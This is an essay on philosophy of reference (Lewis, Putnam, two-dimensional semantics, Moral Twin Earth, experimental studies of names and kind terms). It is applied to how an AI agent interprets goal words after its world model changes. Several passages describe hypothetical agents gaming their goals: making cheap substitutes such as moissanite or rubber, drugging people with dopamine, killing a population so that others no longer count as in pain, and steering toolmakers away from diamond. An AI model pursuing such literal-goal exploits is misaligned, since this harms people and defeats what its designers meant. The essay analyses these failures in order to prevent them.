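Lewis replies to Putnam that fit alone does not determine reference. Some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that they mark real similarities among things. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes a constraint in addition to fit, by which a more natural property is more eligible to be what a word refers to. This constraint applies to the referents themselves, whatever the theory says, so it is not another claim in the theory that could be reinterpreted like the rest.

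Scholars dispute how far Lewis relied on this idea. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson says the orthodox reading of Lewis is that a predicate means the most natural property more or less consistent with its use. He reports that Wolfgang Schwarz considers this a misinterpretation. An agent can use the rule whether or not Lewis held it.

The rule helps with carbonado if the agent scores whole kinds instead of single stones. Suppose one diamond in ten is carbonado, and a kind's score is the average of its members' scores. With the first set of weights, "clear diamond" scores 1.0 and "diamond" scores 0.95. "Diamond" is the more natural kind, because its members share a lattice that explains how they behave, whereas "clear diamond" leaves out some stones with the same lattice. The agent chooses "diamond" if naturalness can outweigh a difference of 0.05, but if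 naturalness only breaks ties, it still chooses "clear diamond" and excludes carbonado.

To answer Putnam, naturalness has to do more than break ties. *Lewis on magnetism* points out that the constraint is supposed to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true, such as "all diamonds are clear" in this example. But the designers must then decide how much naturalness counts and justify that weight too. If it counts for too much, the agent may settle on carbon and value soot, since a chemical element is at least as natural a kind as a crystal. Naturalness also doesn't rule out moissanite, which has a natural enough lattice of its own.

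### Meeting the wording and missing the point

An agent that acts on a description will look for the easiest way to satisfy it. If it uses the first weights as a utility function, a moissanite is worth 0.8 of a diamond, and the agent will make moissanite whenever a diamond takes more than 1.25 times as much effort. The designers should have the agent use the score once, to identify the valued kind, and then value only members of that kind. The detective's clues work the same way. The guests use them to find out who X is, and a suspect who fits most of the clues does not count as partly X.

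Even an exact description can include things its designers never thought of. Their original utility function counted every carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms as diamond. Neopentane, a flammable gas, has one such atom at the centre of each molecule, so one in five of its carbon atoms counts. In butyl rubber, which manufacturers use for inner tubes, the figure is about one in four. Diamond still scores highest per carbon atom, but an agent that found rubber much easier to make could score well by making large amounts of it instead.

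Naturalness is more useful here than it was against moissanite. "Carbon atom with four carbon neighbours" covers a crystal, a gas and part of a rubber, which have little else in common. The crystal is a far more natural kind than this mixture, and it is the kind the designers were trying to describe. An agent that looked for the most natural kind near its instructions would probably find the crystal. An agent that followed the instructions literally would not notice anything wrong, because the rubber in inner tubes also satisfies them.

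## Deciding whether a value word names a role or what fills it

If an agent uses a description once to find a kind, and then values only members of that kind, it has already chosen one reading of its goal. That reading suits the collector who wants stones from underground, but not the machinist who would accept boron nitride.

The *role* of a term is the pattern of causes and effects tied to it, and the *realizer* is whatever occupies that pattern. A value term can then have at least three readings:

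- **The role itself:** the agent values anything that does the job.
- **The local realizer:** in each possible world it considers, the agent finds the kind of thing that normally does the job there, and values that kind.
- **The actual realizer:** the agent finds the kind that does the job in the actual world, and values that kind in every possible world.

The first two are easy to confuse because they agree whenever only one kind of thing does the job and every member of that kind does it. In one possible future, toolmakers have replaced diamond with boron nitride, and the only diamond blades left are two in a museum. The table shows what the agent would value there under each reading, if the role is to cut hard metal.

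| Object in that future | Role itself | Local realizer | Actual realizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron nitride blade that cuts | Valued | Valued | No value |
| Boron nitride blade too cracked to cut | No value | Valued | No value |
| Diamond blade that cuts | Valued | No value | Valued |
| Diamond blade too cracked to cut | No value | No value | Valued |

The machinist wants the first reading, and the collector wants something close to the third. The second would suit a museum that collects whatever toolmakers use in each period.

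### Worlds taken as actual and as counterfactual

Philosophers keep these readings apart with a notation called two-dimensional semantics. Chalmers's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* introduces it with the word "water" and Putnam's imaginary compound XYZ. The word applies to H₂O, but if the clear liquid in our oceans had turned out to be XYZ, the word would have applied to XYZ. Yet given that water is in fact H₂O, we don't say that a world with XYZ in its oceans has oceans of water. In the first judgement we suppose that the XYZ world is our own, and in the second we compare it with ours.

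A table can show both at once. Each row is a world taken as actual, each column is a world taken as counterfactual (a way things might have gone), and each cell gives what "water" picks out in the column's world if the row's world is actual.

| | H₂O-world as counterfactual | XYZ-world as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| **H₂O-world as actual** | H₂O | H₂O |
| **XYZ-world as actual** | XYZ | XYZ |

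The entries differ between rows but stay the same within each row. In the table for a phrase such as "whatever fills the oceans", both rows are H₂O, XYZ. In the table for "H₂O", every cell is H₂O.

Frank Jackson, who developed a version of the theory, calls the function given by a row the *C-intension* (for "counterfactual"). The function along the diagonal, where each world is both actual and under consideration, is the *A-intension* (for "actual"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Jackson thinks the A-intension is what competent speakers share. They know that "water" applies to whatever chemical kind explains the behaviour of the liquid in their lakes and streams, even if they have never heard of hydrogen.

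An agent needs both dimensions because it faces two kinds of uncertainty. When it learns chemistry or nuclear physics, it finds out which row it is in. When it makes plans, it stays in that row and compares columns, since each plan leads to a different possible future. Let *i* be a hypothesis about what has filled the role so far, *j* a possible outcome, and V(*i*, *j*) the amount, in outcome *j*, of whatever fills the role according to *i*. On the actual-realizer reading, the expected utility of an action *a* is

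EU(*a*) = Σᵢ P(*i*) Σⱼ P(*j* | *a*, *i*) · V(*i*, *j*).

Suppose an agent wants to fill a reservoir with water, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that water is H₂O and a 20 per cent chance that it is XYZ. It can make 100 litres of either liquid. Making H₂O has an expected value of 80 litres of water, and making XYZ has an expected value of 20. If the agent first tests a sample from a lake, it can be sure of making 100 litres of water, so the test is worth up to 20 litres. If both liquids do everything water does, an agent that valued only the role would get 100 litres of what it values either way, and would have no reason to run the test.

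An agent whose goal had only one dimension of meaning would make mistakes. If its goal were "H₂O" and the lakes turned out to hold XYZ, it would keep making the wrong liquid. If its goal were "whatever fills the lakes" and it identified that liquid separately in each possible future, it could drain the H₂O from the lakes, refill them with XYZ, and count that as success.

The agent could make the second mistake even with the right table if it worked out its row again after acting, because XYZ would by then fill the actual world's lakes. The row should therefore depend only on what filled the role before the agent began to act. This is the same precaution as fixing the drawer of samples on a certain date.

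### Two questions for the designers

Jackson's way of finding out what a word means is to consider possible cases, first as actual and then as counterfactual, and see how one would apply the word. Designers can do the same for a goal. The diamond agent might ask them:

1. Suppose a laboratory finds that the stones in the drawer are moissanite and always have been. Would you want more moissanite?
2. Suppose the stones are diamond, as we think, and somebody offers you moissanite that does everything you use them for. Would you accept it instead?

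The first question concerns a change of row, and the second a change of column. Designers who answer yes and then no are using "diamond" like "water", for whatever those stones really are. Answering yes to both suggests that they want the role. If they answer no to both, that suggests they wanted carbon all along and would feel cheated to learn that the stones in the drawer were something else.

The agent should make clear that the first question is about stones, not labels. Robert Stalnaker's version of the table includes worlds in which people use a word with a different meaning. In one such world, "Hesperus", an old name for Venus as the evening star, might name Mark Twain. Such a table is useful for studying conversation, but an agent that used it to interpret its goal could change the goal by changing how people speak. Chalmers's version avoids this by asking whether one could coherently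 accept a full description of a world and still deny the sentence in question. Nobody in that world has to use the word, so we can judge that "language exists" is false of a universe that contains only a giant lump of salt.

Chalmers and Jackson proposed that the full description should cover microphysics and conscious experience, say where the speaker is, and add that there is nothing else. Designers who have never heard of neutrons can't understand such a description, so their answers before the shift will cover only the possibilities they can describe. Chalmers's claim is about what ideal reasoning could settle. Jackson also allows that a word's meaning may be too indefinite to decide a hard case, as Schloeder argued about "lead", and that people may then have good practical reasons to change that meaning.

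Soames, in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, gives a well-known objection to treating "water" as short for "the *actual* stuff that fills the lakes". "Actual" refers to the speaker's world, but people in another possible world could believe that water is wet without believing anything about our world, so the phrase doesn't give the meaning of "water". An agent can still use the phrase as a rule for finding the right liquid.

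Soames's point suggests a precaution for copying goals. If designers on Earth write "the stuff that fills the lakes around here" and send the same sentence to an agent on Twin Earth, they have given it a different goal. They should first find out what that stuff is and send its chemical description, or send a sample.

### Ten units of the original or twenty-five of a substitute

Suppose the agent can't get an answer from its designers and has to choose between two options. Option A produces 10 units of the actual realizer, which also plays the role. Option B produces 25 units of an engineered substitute that plays the role but has a different nature.

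| Option | Value if the term names the role | Value if the term names the actual realizer |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 units of the original | 10 | 10 |
| B: 25 units of the substitute | 25 | 0 |

Let *r* be the probability the agent gives to the role reading. Option A is worth 10 whatever the term names, and option B has an expected value of 25*r*. The agent should therefore choose B if

25*r* > 10, that is, if *r* > 0.4.

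So an agent that thinks the realizer reading is more likely, and gives it 55 per cent, will still choose the substitute.

This assumes that one unit is worth the same on both readings, and nothing in the example justifies that. If a unit matters *k* times as much on the role reading as on the realizer reading, the threshold becomes

*r* = 2 / (2 + 3*k*).

The threshold falls to 0.25 with *k* = 2 and rises to about 0.57 with *k* = ½. The designers would have to say how much they would give up for a unit on each reading. If they had thought about that, they could probably have told the agent which reading they meant.

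We can also calculate the value of an answer. If the agent could find out before choosing, it would get 25 with probability *r* and 10 otherwise, for an expected value of 10 + 15*r*. At *r* = 0.4 this is 16, compared with 10 for choosing without an answer. The answer is therefore worth up to 6 units, more than half of what option A would produce, so an agent close to the threshold should make a considerable effort to ask.

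If the designers never decided between role and realizer, *r* may not be the probability of any fact. In that case, it is a weight that somebody chose, and the agent should report it as one.

An agent that values the role will accept poor substitutes if its designers leave too much out of their description of the role. Pärnpuu mentions a system that is told to make humans happy and puts everybody on a continuous dopamine drip. The drip fills the role if the role is only to produce pleasant feelings. If the designers add that happiness comes from friendships and work going well, and that it leads people to look after both, the drip no longer qualifies. But every addition also excludes some acceptable substitutes, and a complete enough description of what diamond does would fit nothing except diamond.

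An agent that values the particular thing that fills a role makes the opposite mistake. If it wants its patients to keep their hearts, it may refuse to let a surgeon replace a failing heart with a pump, even though the patients only want their blood to circulate.

The local-realizer reading fails in a less obvious way, because it makes diamond lose its value if boron nitride becomes the usual material for cutting, even though no diamond has changed. An agent that can make boron nitride cheaply therefore has a motive to get toolmakers to stop using diamond.

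### Pain that does not do what pain does

Sometimes the designers would want to protect both the role and what fills it. David Lewis's example is pain, which he defined as the state that fills a certain causal role, roughly the state that injury produces and that makes people wince and try to get away.

Lewis imagined two people who cause trouble for simple versions of this definition. A madman has the same brain state we have when we are in pain, but in him it follows moderate exercise on an empty stomach, turns his thoughts to mathematics, and gives him no desire to stop it. A Martian behaves as we do when something injures him, but he has no neurons. When somebody pinches his skin, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid. Lewis thought both might be in pain.

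An agent that wanted to reduce pain would help the Martian and ignore the madman if it identified pain by its role, and would do the reverse if it identified pain with the state that fills that role in actual humans. *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities*, a blog post on Lewis's view, considers making "pain in humans" refer, in every possible world, to the state that plays the role in humans in our world. This is easy to do, but the post concedes that "pain in humans" does not mean the same as "pain".

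On Lewis's own solution, somebody is in pain if they are in the state that occupies the role for the appropriate population. Lewis (1983) explains in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that the madman might be in pain because of what his state does in others of his kind, rather than in him. The Martian is in pain because his state plays the role among Martians. Lewis gave four considerations for choosing the population. It should preferably be us, since the word is ours, and it should preferably include the person in question, be one in which that person is not exceptional, and be a natural kind such as a species.

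These considerations can conflict, and Lewis offered no formula for weighing them. *Of Mice and Madmen*, an undated draft, argues that the problem is much larger, because Lewis defines an individual's mental state mainly by what is typical of a population. His method would therefore let us interpret anyone as being in pain or in pleasure, whatever is going on inside them. The paper doesn't present this as a reason to reject Lewis's general approach.

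Even a moderate version of this problem would be dangerous in an agent. Suppose a population has 100 members. In 90 of them, a certain brain state follows injury and makes them wince. In the other ten, it follows exercise and turns their thoughts to mathematics. Under Lewis's rule, the ten are in pain after exercise because of the state's role in most of the population. If the 90 died, the state's typical effect would be an interest in mathematics, and the ten would no longer count as being in pain, although nothing in them had changed. An agent that minimised pain under this rule would therefore have a reason to kill the 90 beyond preventing the 90's own pain. The designers could remove this reason by fixing the population at a date before the agent acts, or by counting its past members.

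Lewis holds that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing, so a theory of which states are pain is already a theory of how they feel. Many people would object that an agent could get every causal role right and still miss what makes pain bad, which is how it feels. In his 1983 *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis discusses Vegemite, a yeast spread whose taste nobody knows without trying it. He argues that the taster gains some abilities, such as being able to recognise or imagine the taste, but learns no new fact. He compares people to a device that can store any amount of information about a pattern but can't make a template for recognising it until it has been shown an example.

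If Lewis is right, an agent that has never been in pain can have all the information about pain and may only be bad at recognising it. If he is wrong, a machine that feels nothing could have both the role and its realizer, and an agent using either reading would protect that machine for no reason. Neither reading lets the agent find out whether Lewis is right. For ordinary cases, the designers could cover both the madman and the Martian by telling the agent to count a state as pain if it plays the role in the individual, or if it is the same kind of state as one that normally plays the role in the individual's species.

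### Whether "right" works like "water"

Moral words are harder to classify than the earlier examples, whose roles are fairly clear. Philosophers have tried treating them both as names for a role and as names for what fills it. Jackson's *moral functionalism* applies Lewis's method of definition to ethics. It starts with everyday claims about which acts are right, how rightness is connected with fairness and blame, and how judging an act right tends to motivate people. Jackson expects people to revise these claims as they argue about them. He defines rightness as whatever property fills the place of "right" in the version they would eventually settle on.

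Richard Boyd's account resembles the causal criterion. He holds that "good" refers to the property that causally regulates how people use the word, in a way that tends to make what they say about goodness more accurate over time. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, Etc., gives the example that if our practices of praise and blame are regulated by whether an act maximises happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.

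Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to such accounts in the early 1990s with a variation on Putnam's planet. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to settle disputes, but a different property regulates their use of it. Suppose this property is conformity to certain duties, one of which forbids lying. A visitor from Earth says it is right to tell a lie that spares somebody great suffering, and a local says it is not. If the causal account is correct, both are speaking the truth about different properties, so they don't disagree. Horgan and Timmons think we would accept this result for "water" but not for "right", because the two people plainly disagree about what to do. In the table, "right" seems to need the same entry in every row, unlike "water", which has a different entry in each.

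The choice of the two properties makes no difference to the argument. Muñoz, in *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, has pleasure regulate our word "good" and beauty regulate the twins' word. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, reports that the argument is meant to threaten any view, not only Boyd's, on which natural facts settle the moral facts and moral words have reasonably definite referents. Horgan and Timmons later extended it to Jackson's view, since the twins might settle on a different set of moral claims from ours.

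An agent could face this problem on Earth. Suppose its designers give it thousands of examples of acts that people called right, and it later discovers that those people were influenced mainly by the social rank of the person acting. A crude causal account would imply that "right" refers to the acts of high-ranking people, and that the agent should encourage more of them.

Väyrynen (2018) argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to this objection, because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference, which requires a property to do more than cause people to use a word. In the example, people who learned how much rank had influenced them would probably withdraw their praise rather than go on to make more accurate claims about rank. So rank would not be what "right" refers to, and the agent could discover this by checking which judgements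 survive when people learn what influenced them. It is less clear that the constraint helps if the twins examine their duties just as carefully and become more confident in them.

Janice Dowell questions whether the thought experiment is evidence at all. Competent speakers of English can be expected to have reliable intuitions about English words, but she argues that this competence doesn't extend to words in an imagined language. Jorn Sonderholm also tried to explain the intuitions away, and Horgan and Timmons replied in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Dowell's doubt is reasonable for a language that nobody speaks, but an agent can avoid it by asking its designers about their own word. It can ask whether they would want more of whatever their judgements had been tracking if this turned out to be rank, which is a question about rows and doesn't involve twins.

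Other philosophers accept the intuition and try to explain why the reference of "right" is stable. Like Lewis in his reply to Putnam, Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson appeal to the idea that natural properties are more eligible to be referred to. If one moral property is eligible enough, both planets' words will refer to it even though they are used differently. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, gets a similar result by combining a theory of interpretation with assumptions about what is right and wrong. If either account is correct, the two planets really disagree. But to apply either one, an agent would have to know which property is eligible or which moral assumptions are true, and this is a large part of what its designers hoped to learn from the word.

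An agent that knew both sets of facts would still have a decision to make. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is right and what is right in the twins' sense. The visitor must still choose which of the two to consult when deciding what to do, and learning more about what either word means would not settle that choice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, cares about what moral words stand for, not the words themselves. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, three people find a pie that nobody owns, and one of them, Zaire, wants all of it. Yudkowsky says that a third each is fair. If Zaire uses "fair" for a division that gives him everything, he has attached the word to a different function, and he and Yudkowsky want different things. Some philosophers had told Yudkowsky that this sounds like rigid designation, in which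 a word picks out the same thing in every possible world. He rejects the label because he cares about the function that divides the pie equally, whatever anybody calls it. Similarly, if somebody reprogrammed his brain to count paperclips, he would no longer be trying to do what is right, and paperclips would not have become right.

This is good advice for storing a goal. An agent that keeps the function has no reason to change how people talk, and a new use of the word "fair" does not change its goal. Following the advice also means accepting the conclusion that Horgan and Timmons found incredible, because the visitor and the twin would merely want different things.

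Yudkowsky's proposal is harder to apply to rightness than to a pie. He admits that people can't read their own source code. People shown the complete function for what they value could still wonder whether it was really right, so the designers would have trouble checking it. The function also needs inputs. For dividing a pie, these are the quantity of pie and the number of people, but the list of values he quotes begins with life and consciousness, and an agent with a new world model must first find out what those are.

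## What experiments show about how people use such words

An agent told to protect "life" or "consciousness" needs to know which criterion people follow when they use those words. If people use "life" for whatever shares the underlying nature of familiar living things, the agent should apply the causal criterion. If they use it for whatever grows, feeds and reproduces, the descriptive criterion fits better. Philosophers have mostly answered such questions by consulting their own judgements about imagined cases, such as Kripke's story of Gödel and Schmidt. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked people with no training in philosophy about similar stories. The results support Kripke fairly well for personal names, but much less clearly for words that name kinds, as "water" and "diamond" do.

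### Whom a name is about

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues gave four short stories, all in English, to 31 Western students at Rutgers University in the United States and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. One story was Kripke's own, in which a character named John has heard nothing about Gödel except that he wrote the proof. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who discovered the proof or the person who claimed credit for it. A second story had the same plot, with the Chinese astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih stealing a discovery about the times of the solstices.

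Each answer that fitted the causal theory earned one point, so a student could score from 0 to 2 on these two stories. The Western students averaged 1.13 and the Chinese students 0.63, which means the Western students gave the causal answer a little over half the time and the Chinese students a little under a third of the time. The researchers had predicted such a difference because earlier psychological research suggested that East Asians rely more on similarity when they classify things, and Westerners more on causes.

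The Western and Chinese students did not differ significantly on the other two stories, averaging 1.23 and 1.32. These stories followed Kripke's discussion of the prophet Jonah, in which everything people believe about a man is false. In one, German students learn about Attila, a merciless king who founded their country, but the legend grew out of the life of a gentle nobleman called Raditra. The descriptive answer is that the speaker is talking about nobody real, and Machery and colleagues suggest that people may find this too uncharitable. If they are right, people might also be reluctant to tell an agent that the thing it values never existed.

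The disagreement within each group matters more for an agent than the cultural difference, which attracted the most attention. Even the Western students, whose answers came closer to Kripke's, were almost evenly split over the Gödel case, so a team of designers from one country could easily be split too.

Part of the disagreement may come from how participants understood the question. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood asked 73 people how they had read it, and 44 said it was about whom John *thinks* he is talking about. Sytsma and Livengood then tried a clearer version, which asked whom the participants themselves would take John to be talking about.

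Van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, combined 13 studies with a total of 4,691 participants. The table shows their estimates of how often people gave the causal answer.

| Group | All stories | Gödel stories, original design | Gödel stories, clearer question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westerners | 58% | 55% | 66% |
| East Asians | 50% | 36% | 39% |

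In the studies that gave both groups the original Gödel stories, Westerners were 1.36 times as likely to choose the causal answer (95 per cent confidence interval 1.20 to 1.54). So the cultural difference is probably real, but it seems to be specific to this type of story, because the two groups did not differ on the other types.

Results also vary widely around these averages. From the spread of past results, van Dongen and colleagues predict that a new study would find between 35 and 77 per cent causal answers among Westerners, and between 19 and 80 per cent among East Asians. Differences in design accounted for about half of the variation among Westerners and almost two-thirds among East Asians, but no single design feature had a consistent effect. An agent that knew only its designers' nationality could therefore infer little about what they meant by a name.

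### What people do with the name

Genoveva Martí objected that these experiments test people's opinions about reference rather than how they use names. The two can differ, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. She suggested ending the story with John saying that it is a sad day because Gödel turns out to have been a thief and a liar, then asking participants what they think of his reaction. A participant who replies that John is right has used "Gödel" for the thief without being asked for a theory about the name.

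Edouard Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly De Blanc replied in 2009 with a different test, which they gave to people in India, Mongolia and France. In their story, Tsu Ch'ung Chih is a thief, but a student named Ivy knows him only as the man who worked out the solstices, and she says that he was a great astronomer. Asked whether her claim was true or false, about a third of participants said it was true, so they seem to have used the name for the real discoverer. If this is right, people differ in how they use names as well as in what they think about them.

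Martí doubted that this was a test of usage either. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, share her original objection but agree with Machery on this point. A participant who calls Ivy's claim true makes the same claim, and so uses the name. "False" is weaker evidence, because someone who could not tell whom the name referred to might also say it. The test also supplies the sentence for the participant. Devitt and Porot prefer *elicited production*, in which people respond to a story in their own words.

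Devitt and Porot also found a bias in the earlier stories. The narrator asks readers to suppose that Tsu Ch'ung Chih did not make the discovery. No competent speaker would say this if the name simply meant "the man who made the discovery", as the oldest descriptive theory implies. Devitt and Porot rewrote the story so that the name appeared once and "that man" replaced it afterwards. They then asked American participants recruited online for their opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Nineteen of 20 answers fitted the causal theory, typically by criticising him for the theft.

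A defender of the descriptive theory could reply that the story gave the name a new meaning. Readers had just learned about a man who stole a discovery, and they might have used "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" for whoever fitted that description. Devitt and Porot therefore asked another group what they would say to somebody from Hong Kong, where people in the story still know the name only through the discovery. Of the 19 answers the researchers could classify, 89 per cent fitted the causal theory.

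In another story, Belgian children learn that Ambiorix led the Gauls against the Romans and killed scores of legionnaires. Historians then discover that he was an admired peacetime leader who never fought the Romans, and that his friends invented the tales. When asked what history books should now say about him, all 14 people whose answers could be classified treated him as real. If an agent valued Ambiorix's tomb, ordinary usage would support continuing to protect it.

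These results count strongly against the idea that a name refers to whoever fits its best-known description. They don't show that there was no cultural difference, because Devitt and Porot didn't test anyone in Hong Kong. Their samples were also small, and they were testing the theory that a single description determines what a name refers to, although they think similar evidence would count against theories that use a cluster of descriptions.

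Their data also show how much a question's wording can matter. In a pilot study, they asked directly whom the name "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" refers to, and 53 per cent gave the causal answer. The figure rose to 80 per cent when they made one small change to the story and added a reminder to accept it as true. When they asked whether Ambiorix was "a legendary person who did not really exist", 67 per cent rejected the statement. They then removed the words about a legendary person, and 81 per cent of a new group rejected it, though this difference could be due to chance. If an agent asked its designers only one of these questions, the answer might depend more on the wording than on their goal.

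### Whether the liquid on Twin Earth is water

People disagree about words that name kinds, even familiar ones such as "cat". In 1996 Braisby, Franks and Hampton adapted Putnam's Twin Earth story to test such words. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* reports that only 58 per cent of responses agreed with the causal theory in one of their experiments, and 76 per cent in another. Some participants also contradicted themselves by giving the same verdict on the statement that Tibby is a cat, although not a mammal, and the statement that she is not a cat, but a robot controlled from Mars. Braisby and his colleagues concluded that these people were switching between two meanings of "cat".

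If people know that a word has two meanings, they should be willing to say so. In 2009 Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja let participants answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" when asked whether something belonged to a kind. Only 17 per cent chose that answer. Genone and Lombrozo (2012) proposed a different explanation, that the word has one meaning and people consult two sorts of evidence when they apply it. Most of their participants used both descriptions and causal history to judge what a word referred to, and few relied consistently on only one of them.

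Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that words for kinds have two readings, referring causally in some conversations and descriptively in others, so each theory is right some of the time. A problem for this view is that the two readings usually agree. "There is water in the reservoir" is true whether "water" means H₂O or the clear liquid people drink, and the speaker has probably never chosen between them. Nichols and colleagues think this is harmless. Michael Devitt and Brian Porter, in the study of biological kind terms, reply that a word isn't ambiguous unless people regularly use it in each of its senses, and see no sign that people do this with "water".

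Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, asked about the two senses separately, using Putnam's Twin Earth liquid. The theories they compared make different predictions about what people will say:

- If only appearance counts, the liquid is simply water.
- If only the hidden structure counts, it is simply not water.
- If people combine both in a single judgement, they might say either of these things, or call the liquid "sort of" water.
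- If people apply each test separately, the liquid is water in one sense and not water in another.

Across four experiments, people tended to agree that the liquid is water in one sense but ultimately not truly water in another. Tobia and colleagues call this a *dual character* pattern and take it to support the last theory. They found a similar effect of setting when they described a fish that scientists had made by modifying salmon genes. Participants were more willing to call it salmon in a legal context than in a scientific one.

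One reason for caution is that people readily accept statements that begin with "there is a sense in which". There is a sense in which a rubber duck is a duck, but few people would conclude that "duck" has one meaning for birds and another for bath toys. This objection doesn't apply to the salmon result, which depends on a change of setting rather than on that phrase.

Other ways of asking have produced differing results. In three experiments, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019, *Reports from Twin Earth*) found that people treat both appearance and underlying nature as central. They also report that the more a new sample resembled the standard samples, the more readily people counted it as the same kind. This looks more like a single judgement combining two criteria than two separate senses of a word.

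In a later experiment, reported in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), Haukioja, Toorman and colleagues gave 600 people online stories in which someone discovers samples that look exactly like a familiar kind but have a different deep structure. They used three different sets of questions and did not find the pattern that ambiguity would produce. The answers were consistent with the view that only underlying nature counts. Two of the researchers, Haukioja and Jylkkä, had also worked on the 2019 study, so the disagreement between the studies is not just one between rival camps with different methods.

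These results have different implications for the diamond agent. If only underlying nature counts, people who say "diamond" do not mean moissanite, however much it looks like diamond. If appearance also counts and resemblance is a matter of degree, they may be more willing to call moissanite a diamond than to call glass one. That willingness still wouldn't justify valuing moissanite at some fraction of a diamond, because people can partly accept a borderline case and have no use for it.

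### An animal that did and did not exist

Devitt and Porter wanted to know whether the apparent confusion would disappear if people used a kind term in their own words, as it mostly had for names. They adapted a story from Nichols and colleagues in which medieval biologists described an animal they called the "catoblepas", which resembled a bull and had scales, poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. No such animal ever lived, but historians discover that the biologists had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. The descriptive criterion implies that catoblepas never existed, while the causal criterion implies that they still live in Africa.

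Devitt and Porter expected most people to follow the causal criterion. They asked 80 people what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Thirty wrote as if the animals were real and 23 as if they were not. The other 27 answers were unusable. One of these said that catoblepas were wildebeest and therefore did not exist. The researchers then asked new groups to judge particular statements.

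| Task | Answers counted | Treated catoblepas as real |
|---|---|---|
| Say what textbooks should write | 53 | 57% |
| Judge "Catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described in the Middle Ages" | 38 | 89% |
| Judge "Catoblepas did not really exist" | 40 | 17.5% |
| Choose between similar statements | 38 | 58% |

The two middle rows show that people can't simply belong to two camps with fixed opinions. Let A be the share of people who would accept that catoblepas were real if asked only about that, and B the share who would accept that they did not exist if asked only about that. The share who would accept whichever statement they were shown is at least

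A + B − 1 = 0.89 + 0.825 − 1 ≈ 0.72.

If the two groups were alike, at least seven people in ten would therefore have agreed with either statement. Devitt and Porter tested this by showing both statements, one after the other, to 62 new participants. Thirty agreed with both and one rejected both, so half contradicted themselves. This is lower than 72 per cent, probably because some people noticed the conflict when they read the second statement.

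Several participants explained their answers. Some said the animals were real because the biologists had seen wildebeest, but that nothing matched the name they had been given. None mentioned that "catoblepas" might have two meanings. Participants who judged a single statement rated their confidence at over 8 out of 10 on average, whichever statement they had seen.

Devitt and Porter conclude that their own test was probably faulty because the participants had only just met the word "catoblepas". With no established use to draw on, the participants had to guess what the experimenters meant by it, so their answers could not show how a community uses the word. The researchers recommend testing familiar words in realistic situations, which would also exclude scenarios about robot cats.

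This is good advice for linguists, but an agent can follow only half of it. It can ask about "diamond", a word its designers have used for years, but it can't confine itself to realistic situations, because an ontology shift consists of discoveries that seemed unrealistic beforehand. It should at least ask each question in both directions. If a designer agrees that a strange new stone is diamond, and next week agrees that it is not, the agent should count neither answer as evidence of what she means.

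### Telling the explanations apart

These mixed results have three main explanations. Some people may use a word causally and others descriptively. Each person may have two meanings for the word. Or each person may have a single meaning with two criteria that normally agree, and no settled answer when they conflict.

Suppose ten designers hear about a stone that looks and cuts exactly like diamond but contains no carbon, and six of them call it diamond. The agent can learn more by asking the same people again, first in different words and then in a different practical setting, such as an order for saw blades or a geological survey.

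| Explanation | After rewording | In a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| People use the word differently | Each designer answers as before | Each designer answers as before |
| Each person has two meanings | Answers stay the same if the setting makes the meaning clear | Answers change with the setting |
| One meaning has two criteria | Answers may change | Answers may change |

If the designers simply differ, six would be satisfied with the new stone and four would feel cheated. The agent should not give the stone 60 per cent of a diamond's value, since none of the ten wants that. It should keep track of who gave each instruction. If the word is ambiguous, the agent should record the setting too, because "get more diamond" may mean different things in the workshop and the museum. If one meaning has two criteria, there may be no existing answer to whether the new stone counts as diamond. The agent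 should then tell the designers that they are making a decision, so that they don't mistake their first reaction for what they always meant.

Differences between people can't be the whole explanation, since half the participants in the catoblepas test contradicted themselves. Ambiguity is a better explanation, because listeners tend to interpret an ambiguous sentence in whatever way makes it true, which would explain why people accepted both statements. But it doesn't easily explain why they were so confident, or why they didn't mention the second meaning when they gave their reasons. The third explanation doesn't easily account for their confidence either, though it fits the reasons given by people who seemed to feel pulled both ways.

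Devitt and Porter doubt that one explanation covers every word. They suggest that a word's criterion depends on what people need it for. Biologists want "predator" to apply to anything that hunts other animals, so a description is enough. Most people have no practical interest in molybdenum and borrow both the word and its reference from chemists. Everyone has a practical interest in water and salmon, and most people also have some curiosity about what these things really are, so both criteria may apply. Even a word that sounds scientific, such as "whale", can follow everyday interests. The philosopher John Dupré pointed out that we don't call dolphins whales simply because they are too small.

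This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, although the 2023 experiment leaves some doubt. On this view, an agent has to find out what each word is used for, because there is no general criterion that it can apply to all words. Jewellers, machinists and mineralogists all use the word "diamond", but they have different interests in the same stones.

### Value words and language models

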